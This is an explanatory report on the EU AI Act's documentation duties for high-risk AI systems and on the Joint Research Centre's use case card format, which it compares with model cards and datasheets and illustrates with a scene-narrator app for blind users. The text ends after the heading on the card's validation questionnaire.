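# Use case cards and the documentation of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: the work of the Joint Research Centre

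## What the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to document

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final version appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It bans some practices, leaves most AI systems largely alone, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A company may sell these systems in the EU only if they meet set requirements, and it must document that they do in a technical file for the authorities, in instructions for its customers and, for many systems, in a public database. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties and changed some of them.

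The Act prescribes what the technical file must contain but, apart from a form for smaller firms, not how to lay it out. Researchers at the Seville and Ispra sites of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, looked for a suitable format. In a 2023 article, Isabelle Hupont, Marina Micheli, Blagoj Delipetrev, Emilia Gómez and Josep Soler Garrido compared existing formats, including model cards (short sheets on a trained model) and datasheets (questionnaires on a dataset). In a 2024 paper, Hupont, David Fernández Llorca, Sandra Baldassarri and Gómez proposed their own format, the use case card, which documents one use of an AI system. Both groups worked from drafts of the Act, which use "user" for what the final law calls the "deployer". Hupont and her co-authors state that the 2024 paper does not give the Commission's position, and the card is not an official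 form.

### Uses, not models

The high-risk rules apply to a system because of what it is intended for. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes the law as risk-based rules on specific uses of AI, and its examples of high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's credit. The underlying technique is a poor guide to the harm a system can do. The same language model may draft advertising copy in one product and rank job applicants in another, but only in the second can an error keep somebody from getting a job. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs or Google's Gemini, in a separate chapter and, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains, regulates them by their capabilities instead.

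Article 3 of the Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends for it, including the setting and conditions of that use. The provider is the person or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer that buys a recruitment tool.

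What the provider writes about a system's purpose counts, whether it appears in the instructions for use, sales materials, promotional statements or technical documentation. A firm therefore cannot advertise a product for choosing staff while describing a more modest purpose in its technical documentation. Besides recording the system's purpose, these materials help determine it in law, and with it the duties that apply. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a guidance page that draws on draft guidelines, accordingly starts with two checks: whether the product is an AI system, and what intended purpose the provider has specified.

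The Act also defines other terms by reference to the intended purpose. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve that purpose, so an accuracy figure means little in law until the provider has stated the purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers must take such misuse into account.

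Under Article 25, a company that makes somebody else's system high-risk by giving it a new purpose becomes the provider of that system. The amended text on EUR-Lex requires the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

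### The two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 has one route for products and another for areas of use. The product route concerns goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys; Annex I of the Act lists the laws in question. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The AI system is a safety component of such a product, or is itself such a product.
2. The product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an outside body checks it before it goes on sale.

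The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. If the product law does not require an outside check, AI inside the product does not become high-risk by this route, however sophisticated it is.

The 2026 regulation narrowed the product route. The European Parliament and Council wrote in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) that the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. New paragraph 1a of Article 6 excludes systems that serve only purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control, in so far as these are unrelated to safety. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system is still a safety component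 if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the provider's account of its purpose does not alone decide its classification on this route. Under paragraph 1c, the outside check no longer counts if the law requires it only for reasons other than safety, such as interference with radio signals.

The regulation moved the EU's machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's articles on documentation, like almost all its other articles, do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law through delegated acts (secondary legislation that it adopts itself), and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which of the Act's requirements it can limit because the product law already protects people equally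 well. It may limit the articles on the technical file and on instructions, so makers of medical devices cannot yet know exactly how much of the Act's paperwork they will face.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system falls under the annex only if it has one of the listed uses. In education, for example, the list includes software that scores exams but not software that plans a school's timetable.

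Article 6(3) lets some of these systems out again. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies where any one of four conditions holds. The provider intends the system

- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
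- to detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- to do preparatory work for an assessment in one of the Annex III uses.

A tool that converts CVs into a common file format would plausibly be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that scores the applicants would not, and it would also be profiling them, which in EU data protection law means processing personal data automatically to evaluate somebody, for instance their work performance, economic situation or health. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if the provider's intended purpose fits one of the four exemptions, because the profiling rule depends on what the system does.

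A provider can claim an exemption without prior approval from an authority. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

### The technical file

For a system that is high-risk, the central document is the technical documentation under Article 11. The provider must draw it up before placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV sets its minimum contents in nine items:

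1. A general description: intended purpose, provider, version, interaction with other hardware and software, user interface, instructions for use.
2. The elements of the system and its development: design choices and the reasons for them, architecture, computing resources, training data, human oversight, cybersecurity, and test reports with dates and signatures.
3. Monitoring, functioning and control: capabilities and limitations, accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk.
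4. Why the performance metrics suit the system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes that the provider makes over the system's lifetime.
7. The harmonised standards that the provider has applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of its own solutions.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that the system meets the requirements.
9. The arrangements for evaluating performance after the sale, including a monitoring plan.

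Most of this documentation concerns engineering. Item 2, by far the longest in the annex, specifies datasheets as the form for describing data. But the file begins with the system's intended purpose, and item 3 requires the provider to state the expected accuracy and the sources of risk in relation to that purpose. A vague statement of purpose therefore weakens much of the documentation that follows.

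The file is written for the national competent authorities and the notified bodies, which are officially designated outside assessors. The AI Office within the Commission, rather than the national authorities, supervises some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those dealing with discrimination, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. Deployers and the public have no general right to see the file.

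Small and medium-sized enterprises may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The 2026 regulation extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies too large to meet the EU's definition of a medium-sized firm. The Commission must provide a form, which firms choosing this option must use and notified bodies must accept. For products in Section A of Annex I, one file covers both the AI Act and the product law.

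### Instructions and registration

Article 13 requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. Much of the content overlaps with the technical file required by Annex IV, but engineers can write much of that file for other engineers, while the instructions have to make sense to deployers such as personnel managers or head teachers. The instructions must give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy the deployer can expect, and the circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they also cover performance for specific groups of people and the kind of input data the system needs. They must also explain how people are to oversee the system and interpret its output, what hardware it needs, how long it should last, how often it needs maintenance and how to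 keep its logs.

Registration makes some information about high-risk systems public. Article 49 requires providers of Annex III systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before the systems go on the market. This requirement does not cover systems that are high-risk only by the product route. Annex VIII lists the contents of the entry, which include a description of the intended purpose, a short account of the data and operating logic, the countries where the system is available, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Public authorities that deploy such a system must also register their use of it, with a summary of their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights.

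Under Article 71, anyone may read these entries, so the instructions written for deployers will reach a much wider audience. However, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. The European Commission's site *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* is labelled "POC", presumably for proof of concept.

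A provider that claims an exemption under Article 6(3) has to register too, but with less detail than before. The 2026 regulation left the wording of Article 49 untouched and cut two points from Annex VIII: the short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the list of countries where the system is available. Outsiders will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition holds. (Article 49 still refers to one of the deleted points, evidently an oversight.)

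### Dates and standards as of December 2026

Providers do not yet have to do most of this. Under the amended Article 113 on EUR-Lex, the rules on classification, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on the amending act on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June. The act is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May, which looks like a slip for 29 June.

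Article 49, which covers registration, is in a section of the Act that the regulation did not postpone, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what, if anything, a provider would have to register before then.

Parliament and Council justified the delay largely by the lack of harmonised standards. Once the Official Journal has published the reference of one of these European technical standards, the law presumes that a system which follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Parliament's briefing reports that by October 2026 one standard was out, on quality management, which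 is a separate duty under Article 17, and the rest were still in development. A provider starting today therefore has little to cite under item 7 of Annex IV for the solutions its technical file has to describe, from data governance to human oversight, and must explain its own approach in detail.

Many systems already on the market will never need technical documentation under the Act. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on sale before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. For example, a provider that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged can keep selling it for years without this documentation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

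## How model cards, datasheets and other formats compare with the Act's requirements

No harmonised standard yet covers the technical file, so a provider's natural starting point is the documentation that AI developers already write. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) describes datasheets and model cards as de facto practice. Both predate the Commission's proposal for the Act and were not designed with EU law in mind.

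### Datasheets

Timnit Gebru and colleagues first published *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, taking the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. According to *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, a comparison of formats for health data, the questionnaire has 56 questions in seven sections. The first section, on motivation, covers who made the dataset, why they made it and who paid for it. The composition section covers what each record represents, how many records there are, what is missing or wrong, and whether the data reveals sensitive facts about people. In the collection section, the makers explain how they obtained and sampled the data, over what period, and whether the people concerned knew and consented. The fourth section covers preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, and the fifth covers uses, including tasks the data should not be used for. The last two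 cover distribution, including licences, and maintenance.

Item 2 of Annex IV requires the provider to describe where its training data came from, what the data covers, and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The answers on composition, collection and preprocessing in Gebru's datasheet questionnaire supply nearly all of this. However, the "datasheets" that the annex requires need not be Gebru's, because the annex does not define the term. They must also describe the training methods, for which the questionnaire has no section.

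A datasheet offers little beyond item 2. It can show that some groups are scarce in the data, which may help to explain lower accuracy for them under item 3. Its section on uses cannot replace the intended purpose in item 1, because it describes uses of the data rather than of the system. For example, a set of street photographs can be suitable for developing an object detector before anybody has decided what the detector is for.

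### Model cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, in work that came largely from Google. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, a paper on labels for medical AI, lists the card's nine sections. They match Annex IV as follows:

| Section of the model card | Contents | Use for Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Item 1, in part |
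| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses out of scope | Item 1, for the model rather than the product |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Item 3 |
| Metrics | Performance measures and the reasons for choosing them | Item 4 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Item 2, in part |
| Training data | The same for the training data, often in brief | Item 2, in part |
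| Quantitative analyses | Test results, broken down by factor | Items 2 and 3 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, risks and mitigations | Items 3 and 5, in part |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice | Item 3 |

A good model card therefore covers much of items 3 and 4. It has no section for the user interface, the hardware, human oversight or cybersecurity. It may mention risks, but item 5 requires a description of the provider's whole system for managing them. It also does not include the standards applied, the declaration of conformity or the monitoring plan in items 7 to 9. Most of these things exist only once there is a product, and the developer of a model may not know which products will use it.

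Pistilli and colleagues were more hopeful in *Stronger Together* (2023). They argued that a model card may contain a considerable amount of what Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV require, and they expected providers to use the format for compliance. Their argument is fair for measured performance and known limitations, but a provider that had only a model card would still need to write most of the technical documentation.

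### Six formats against the draft Act

*Documenting high-risk AI* (Hupont, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) examined more systematically how far existing formats met the draft Act's requirements on technical documentation and on information for users, and whether the formats could serve as a basis for technical standards. According to *AI Cards*, a later paper co-written by Hupont, the article identified 20 pieces of information that the documentation of an AI system and its datasets needs, and assessed six widely used formats.

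IBM's FactSheets covered more of the Act's requirements than any other format. Model cards and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) framework for classifying AI systems came next. The remaining three formats (datasheets, the Dataset Nutrition Label and a framework for accountability in machine learning) covered data well but left out the technical information about the AI system.

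The University of Göttingen's *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* describes a FactSheet as a document in which the provider of an AI service explains the service's purpose, performance, safety and fairness to business customers and regulators. FactSheets probably lead because a finished service is closer than a bare model to what the Act calls an AI system.

The ranking does not mean that a completed FactSheet would satisfy the Act. It is coarse because it uses only 20 elements, whereas an earlier analysis by Golpayegani and others found 50 in Annex IV. Golpayegani and colleagues concede that neither list fully covers both the technical file and the documentation of risk management. The ranking also assesses the blank forms, not what developers write in them. A developer could fill a field for known limitations with one useless sentence.

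### Documentation in the standardisation requests

The 2023 article also made recommendations for developing the formats into standards, but the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* of December 2022 does not include technical documentation among its ten subjects. These are risk management, datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The article came out in May 2023, the month the Commission adopted the request, so it was late to influence the list.

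Golpayegani and colleagues noticed the omission and reported that the standards bodies' work plan had no documentation standard either. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request, adapted it to the final Act and set a new deadline, but kept the same ten subjects. None of them covers the design of the technical documentation itself. The new request does call for technical specifications of Articles 9 to 15 as a whole, including Article 11 on technical documentation, so a committee could write rules on records into a standard on, say, risk management.

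The older formats are closest to the Act on transparency towards users, which corresponds to the instructions for use. A short sheet like a model card could fit more easily into those instructions than into the technical file.

AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has written a non-binding *Technical documentation guideline* for use until harmonised standards arrive. According to tcworld's *Share your AI use case*, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, is developing documentation templates for the Act and has invited organisations to contribute real examples. These guides and templates may save providers a good deal of work, but they do not carry the presumption of conformity.

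### A survey of 36 formats

Many other formats exist besides these six. In *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches*, Micheli, Hupont and colleagues (2023) searched for them. They started with six influential papers, including those on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets, and collected all the works that they could find on Google Scholar up to October 2022 that cited any of the six. Adding the works that the six papers cited brought the total to 2,237. Two researchers checked each title and abstract, which left 87 papers. A closer reading left 41, which together describe 36 formats.

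Of these formats, 18 cover only data, 14 cover data and models, and 4 cover only models. The review classifies the 14 that cover both under "AI system", but a dataset and a model alone do not make a system in the Act's sense. Micheli and colleagues recognise this, and one of their main conclusions is that most formats miss aspects of the whole system: how users interact with it and oversee it, the hardware and software it runs on, and the setting in which it operates.

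The formats are also aimed more at developers than at the officials and assessors who read the technical file required by the Act. Developers are a main audience for 32 of them, auditors for 15, users for 13 and regulators for 12. Only 6 address the people whose data a system uses or whom its output affects. A format for developers can assume knowledge that officials and assessors lack, and omit the legal facts they need first. The review found no format with an explicit focus on regulatory compliance, which it attributes to the early stage of the law.

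Length and layout matter too. Micheli and colleagues counted 15 questionnaires, 15 information sheets (typically a single page), 4 sets of on-screen components that users can combine, and 2 checklists. They thought rigorous questionnaires and well-structured sheets could provide the information that authorities request, and the more concise sheets could go into instructions for use. Checklists with only yes-or-no answers may not be detailed enough for thorough documentation.

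The search method limits what these numbers show, because it could not find formats that neither cited nor influenced one of the six starting papers. According to the paper, documentation under EU data protection law is probably under-represented. Each format was matched to the audiences it seemed to suit, without being tested with them. The paper leaves to future research the user studies needed to find out whether regulators can work with a FactSheet or users understand a model card.

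### The coverage table in the 2024 paper

Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024) make the most direct argument for a new format in *Use case cards*. They used drafts of the Act to draw up nine elements that describe a system's use and bear on its risk level. They then scored seven formats: model cards, FactSheets, the OECD framework, Microsoft's fairness checklist, Meta's method cards and system cards, and AI usage cards from academic researchers. They excluded datasheets and similar formats, which document only data.

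Each format received one of three marks for each element: good coverage, coverage from a technical perspective only, or none. The table has ten rows because the context of use, which the list includes under intended purpose, has its own. For the seven existing formats, the marks add up as follows:

| Element | Good | Technical only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Context of use | 2 | 1 | 4 |
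| User | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| People affected | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Input data | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Outputs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foreseeable misuse | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Type of product | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Safety component | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Application area | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The marks are the paper's own judgements, based on published examples, and some are debatable. Five formats get the top mark for intended purpose, but according to the accompanying text, existing formats ask about it in very broad terms and the examples lack the detail to settle complex legal questions. The table also lists developers as the target readers of model cards, whereas in the Micheli review, which Hupont co-wrote, model cards and FactSheets are two of only four formats that do not have developers as a main audience.

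A more serious objection is that the rows are the elements the use case card was designed to hold, so the card was almost certain to come first. If the rows had covered training data, performance metrics or accuracy for particular groups, model cards and FactSheets would have come out well ahead. The use case card would have been near the bottom because, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, it leaves out technical information and the details of risk management. The choice of criteria also explains why FactSheets led the 2023 comparison, which covered systems and datasets more broadly, while the use case card leads this one, which is about use.

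The two empty rows, product type and safety component, are harder to dismiss, because both come from Article 6 of the Act and a provider needs them to work out whether the product route applies. Companies such as Google and IBM unsurprisingly did not build the categories of EU product law into their forms. A provider could, however, add lines for product type, safety component and application area to a model card in a few minutes. The table therefore shows that some fields are missing, but not that providers need a separate document.

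*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) is not in the table, but it comes closer to the JRC's idea than most of the seven proposals that are. It has cards for four stages: defining the use case, collecting data, developing the model and operating it. The first card describes the situation before AI is introduced, the proposed solution and its components. The developer must also explain why a method without AI would not be enough. The Act does not require this, but the point came up in the researchers' discussions with certification bodies.

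### One object detector, two uses

A better reason for a separate document is that one model can have many uses. Hupont and colleagues give the example of an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in images. A manufacturer can build it into a car to recognise vehicles, road signs and pedestrians, while somebody else can use it for surveillance, to count people at a demonstration.

If a car and a system for counting marchers at a demonstration contain the same trained detector, one datasheet can describe its training images, and one model card can report its design and test results. The description of the use changes almost entirely. In the car, the user is the driver or a fleet operator, the people at risk include pedestrians, and the product is a motor vehicle. The detector is a safety component if the brakes depend on it. At the demonstration, the user may be the police,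 the people affected are the marchers, and the product is software. A foreseeable misuse of that software is to follow individual marchers instead of counting them. Most fields of a use case card would need different answers for the two uses, so each use needs its own card.

Tests on road scenes, however, are weak evidence of accuracy on a dense crowd filmed from a rooftop, so a shared model card would need results for both settings. Retraining the detector on pictures of crowds would produce a different model, so the provider would also need to update the model card and the description of the training data.

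Under the final Act, neither use clearly requires an Annex IV file. The Act's own documentation rules do not apply to the car because the EU's vehicle laws are in Section B of Annex I. Annex III does not list counting people, even when the police do it, so a system that only counts is probably not high-risk. If its provider added face recognition to pick out known individuals, the detector's datasheet and model card would stay the same, but the system would fall under the biometrics heading of Annex III or, if the police used it live in the street, under a ban with narrow exceptions.

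## What a use case card contains and how one is filled in

Use case cards are designed to document a use of AI separately from the model behind it. Hupont and colleagues adapted them from use case modelling, a technique software engineers use to describe what a program should do before they decide how to build it. Each card consists of a table and a diagram. The template and five completed cards are in a public online repository.

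### Use cases in software engineering

In *Use-Case Foundation*, the software engineers Jacobson and Cockburn define a use case as all the ways a particular user can pursue a goal with a system, including those that fail. In their example, an online music portal has a use case called "Browse and Shop", whose "primary actor" is a shopper who wants a new guitar. The system also relies on "supporting actors": a stock control system, a payment system and, for expensive specialist products, a sales adviser.

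The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard set of diagrams for describing software. OMG, the industry consortium that publishes it, prescribes a few simple signs for use cases:

- A rectangle marks the boundary of the system.
- A stick figure outside the rectangle is an actor, meaning a role rather than a particular individual. Other software and hardware can be actors too.
- An oval inside the rectangle is a use case, and a solid line joins it to each actor that takes part.
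- A dashed arrow labelled "include" runs from one use case to another that forms a necessary part of it. At a cash machine, withdrawing money includes identifying the card.
- A dashed arrow labelled "extend" runs from an additional function to the use case it adds to, often under a condition. Online help extends a cash machine transaction if the customer presses the help key.

A solid arrow between two actors means that one is a special kind of the other.

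The diagram names the functions but does not give the steps, so teams usually add a written table, although the standard does not require one. Cockburn (1998), in *Basic Use Case Template*, illustrates such a table with a customer who buys goods from a company. It lists seven steps from the trigger, a purchase request, to success, when the buyer has the goods and the company has the money. "Extensions" cover departures from these steps, such as renegotiating the order if an item is out of stock at step 3. The team lists undecided questions, such as what happens if the credit card is stolen, under "open issues".

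### Matching UML to the Act

Hupont and Gómez had already tried the method on affective computing, the field of AI systems that recognise or respond to people's emotions, in *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022). They had found no standard way to document an AI system's context of use, scope, functional requirements and risks together, so they adapted the UML diagram and Cockburn's table. They also added a field for application areas.

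The 2024 paper extends the approach to AI in general. Hupont and colleagues justify the choice of UML by the close match between the fields of the usual table and the terms of the draft Act:

| Field in the UML table | Term in the draft Act |
|---|---|
| Context of use; scope | Intended purpose |
| Primary actor | User (now "deployer") |
| Stakeholders and interests | People on whom the system is used or whom it affects |
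| Main course | Input data and outputs |
| Open issues | Foreseeable misuse |

Some of these pairs match better than others. Context and scope describe an intended purpose, but the primary actor is whoever starts the use case, and that may not be the deployer. When a recruiter runs a CV-sorting tool, the recruiter is the primary actor, but the employer is the deployer and has the legal duties. A provider who treats the two terms as interchangeable could name the wrong party.

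The last pair, open issues and foreseeable misuse, is the loosest match. Cockburn's open issues are questions for the design team to settle, and a finished product should have few of them. Foreseeable misuse depends on what people do with the product, so it remains possible even when the design is complete. The paper therefore rewrites the field's description to explicitly include misuses.

### The design workshop

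The card took its final form at a two-day workshop with six participants: two Commission policy experts with legal backgrounds and close knowledge of the Act, three Commission scientific officers who specialised in AI, and an outside expert on UML and user experience.

The first day began with a three-hour UML tutorial prepared by the scientific officers and the outside expert. It included three AI systems in ordinary UML format: a music recommender that considers mood, a driver monitor, and a camera that takes a photo when people smile. The group then discussed whether UML could serve as a standard way to document AI uses, whether its diagram and table suited the Act, and whether they would help assess a system's risk level.

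All six agreed that UML overlapped heavily with the Act's requirements, but they found that the table left out the type of product, the application area, and whether the use case was a safety component. They also thought it would be interesting to link each use to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims such as good health and quality education. The Act does not require this, but one comment was that it would help to keep track of beneficial applications.

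The participants also imagined a public collection of completed cards, linked to the registration of high-risk systems. Small companies with little legal help could look up similar products there, and authorities could use it to discuss borderline cases with companies. One participant said the cards "would give companies a hook to go through the AI Act".

On the second day the group added the four fields, agreed on the layout, and drew up lists of product types and application areas from the annexes of the draft Act. They also converted the three tutorial examples into cards and wrote two new cards for a scene narrator and for software that monitors students during exams. The outside expert found the adaptation "straightforward with respect to traditional UML".

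The workshop was a sensible way to find legal gaps in an engineering form because the policy experts knew which facts determine a system's classification. It provides much weaker evidence that UML was the right starting point, since four of the six participants had prepared the tutorial on it and the group did not compare it with another method. The outside expert's remark also does not show how hard the card is for a newcomer. No provider took part, although providers would have to fill in the cards.

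### The finished card

The table is on the left of the card and the diagram on the right. Besides the name of the use case, usually a short verb phrase such as "detect cheating", the table has the following fields:

| Field | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The conditions of normal use, ideally in at most 100 words |
| Scope | What exactly the use case does, with the same recommended limit |
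| Sustainable Development Goals | The UN goals to which the use contributes |
| Type of product | One entry from a fixed list |
| Is it a safety component? | Yes or no |
| Application area(s) | One or more entries from a fixed list |
| Primary actor | Whoever starts the use case |
| Stakeholders and interests | The other people involved or affected, and what is at stake for them |
| Success end condition | The situation once the actor has reached the goal |
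| Failure protection | What the system does if something goes wrong |
| Trigger | The event that starts the use case |
| Main course | The normal steps, in order |
| Extensions | Problems or alternatives at particular steps |
| Open issues | Unresolved matters, including foreseeable misuse |

The card describes the intended purpose through the context of use, the scope and the development goals. The goals have no bearing on risk. A provider lists only the goals that the use supports, so the field can make an application look good but cannot record any goal that the application hinders.

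Three fields bear on risk. One is "type of product", which has a list of 20 entries. Eighteen of them, from toys and lifts to medical devices and motor vehicles, are marked because other EU product laws may apply to them. The remaining two are "other hardware" and "other software". A provider who selects a marked entry should check whether the system is high-risk by the product route.

The paper treats a "yes" in the safety field as a flag for high risk. This is too simple, because the product must also require a third-party conformity assessment. The June 2023 preprint left this condition out and treated every safety component, and every system subject to the listed product laws, as high-risk. The published article includes the condition in its account of the law, but the card has no field for it, so a provider could fill in both product fields correctly and still not know whether the system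 is high-risk.

The provider chooses the application area from a list of 19 marked uses, which follow a draft of Annex III, and 12 unmarked areas such as tourism, marketing and social assistance. A marked entry suggests that the system is high-risk because of its area of use. "Clinical use in medicine and healthcare" is unmarked, presumably because most high-risk medical AI is classified as high-risk through product law. Readers therefore have to consider the three fields together.

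The diagram follows UML, except that the ovals for functions that use AI are blue and those for ordinary functions are white. A system needs at least one blue oval to count as an AI system on the card. In standard UML, use cases describe what a system does without reference to its internal structure, so a face recogniser and a simple on-off switch look alike. The colours depart slightly from this convention, but they let an official see at a glance which parts of a product involve AI.

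A single diagram can have several tables, one for each use case the provider wants to document. The provider decides how finely to divide the system. According to the paper, the risk level of a use case determines that of the system containing it, so a table for a harmless function can reassure a reader even though another function makes the whole system high-risk.

### The scene narrator

Hupont and colleagues demonstrate the card on a phone app for people with visual impairments, modelled on products such as Microsoft's Seeing AI and Google's Lookout. The user wears goggles connected to the phone and takes a picture by pressing a button at the right temple. A synthetic voice then describes the scene, saying, for example, that the user is in an office with four people, that the one on the left is John, and that the exit is at the far end on the left. The app uses AI to detect objects and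 people, read text, recognise faces, and generate sentences and speech.

Filling in the card starts with the diagram, which treats the app as the system and leaves out routine functions such as installation, login and settings. In the four remaining steps, the user opens the app and takes a picture, the app works out a description, and the user listens to it. All the AI is in the third step, so "describe scene" is the main use case, and "include" arrows connect it to the AI functions it needs. This allows one table to document the app instead of a separate one for each function.

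They also show two functions that don't use AI, "take scene photo" and "register familiar person". In the second, the user enters relatives, friends or carers whom the app should recognise. This is an ordinary database function, but the app could not identify anyone without it.

The main actor is the person with the visual impairment. Drawing the diagram led the authors to add two more actors: the surrounding persons, who happen to be in the picture, and the familiar persons, whom the user has registered. Familiar persons are a kind of surrounding person. Similarly, the use case "identify people" extends "detect people", since the app can report that somebody is there without being able to name them.

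The stranger in the picture has not asked for anything and may not know that the app exists. A UML actor normally interacts with the system, so counting bystanders as actors broadens the term. But it ensures that the card includes people whom a developer thinking only of the customer could easily forget, even though the app has to examine a stranger's face to determine that it is not John's.

The next table, for "describe scene", gives the conditions for normal operation under context of use: the user has installed the app, is wearing the goggles and has registered some familiar faces. The scope describes the narration function. The table also lists two development goals (good health and well-being, and reduced inequalities) because the app can help blind people take part in social life.

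The card classes the product as software and has "no" for the safety component, since the app is meant to assist people and not to fulfil a safety function. That answer is questionable because the paper's definition also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety, and a blind person who trusts a wrong description near a staircase could be hurt. A fuller entry would include whether users may rely on the app to move around.

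The card lists two application areas, social assistance and remote biometric identification. Only the second is marked as high-risk, and it is included because the app recognises the faces of familiar people. The paper concludes that the app falls into a high-risk area, and that a provider who wants to sell it as a lower-risk product should remove face recognition. The app could still report that there are four people in the office, but not that one of them is John. "Identify people", "register familiar person" and the familiar persons would be removed from the diagram.

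This is the paper's best argument for the card. Somebody who described the app in a sentence would probably just call it an aid for blind people. The list of areas makes the provider consider each function separately, and the diagram shows which function causes the legal difficulty and what the product would lose without it.

The remaining fields describe how the app works. The main course lists the calls to the AI algorithms. An extension covers the case of a poor-quality picture, and the failure protection is to ask the user to take another. The open issues field records that the app is only for people with visual impairments, that the provider keeps no copies of the pictures, and that it will never use the extracted information for marketing.

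Only the first of these statements is about misuse by the app's users. The other two are promises by the provider, which are useful to know but impossible to verify from the card. The entry would be stronger if it described how the misuse might happen and what the provider does to prevent it. For example, a sighted person might register an acquaintance's face to pick them out in public.

### The authors' limits

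Hupont and colleagues present the card as a preliminary tool for assessing risk levels, not as a complete method of complying with the Act. This is partly because the Act was still being negotiated when they wrote. It is also because, whatever the final wording, a description of the use is, as they put it, "just a small piece of the technical documentation". A provider who concludes from a card that its system is high-risk must still document matters such as risk management and data governance in detail.

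A card supplies much of the general description in item 1 of Annex IV and some material on foreseeable problems for item 3. Golpayegani and colleagues called it the only documentation method designed for the AI Act from the outset, but it is designed to help determine whether the high-risk rules apply, a step that comes before most of the paperwork.

In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hupont and colleagues left open how different industries would adapt the cards and how developers could fit them into their existing work. They planned a second round of validation with providers and users. They also planned a web-based registry where people could edit cards and count, for instance, how many uses fell into each application area.

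## What tests, the final law and later work show about the cards

In the first validation of the card, Hupont and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 11 scientists who contribute to EU digital policy. No providers or users of AI systems took part.

### The questionnaire

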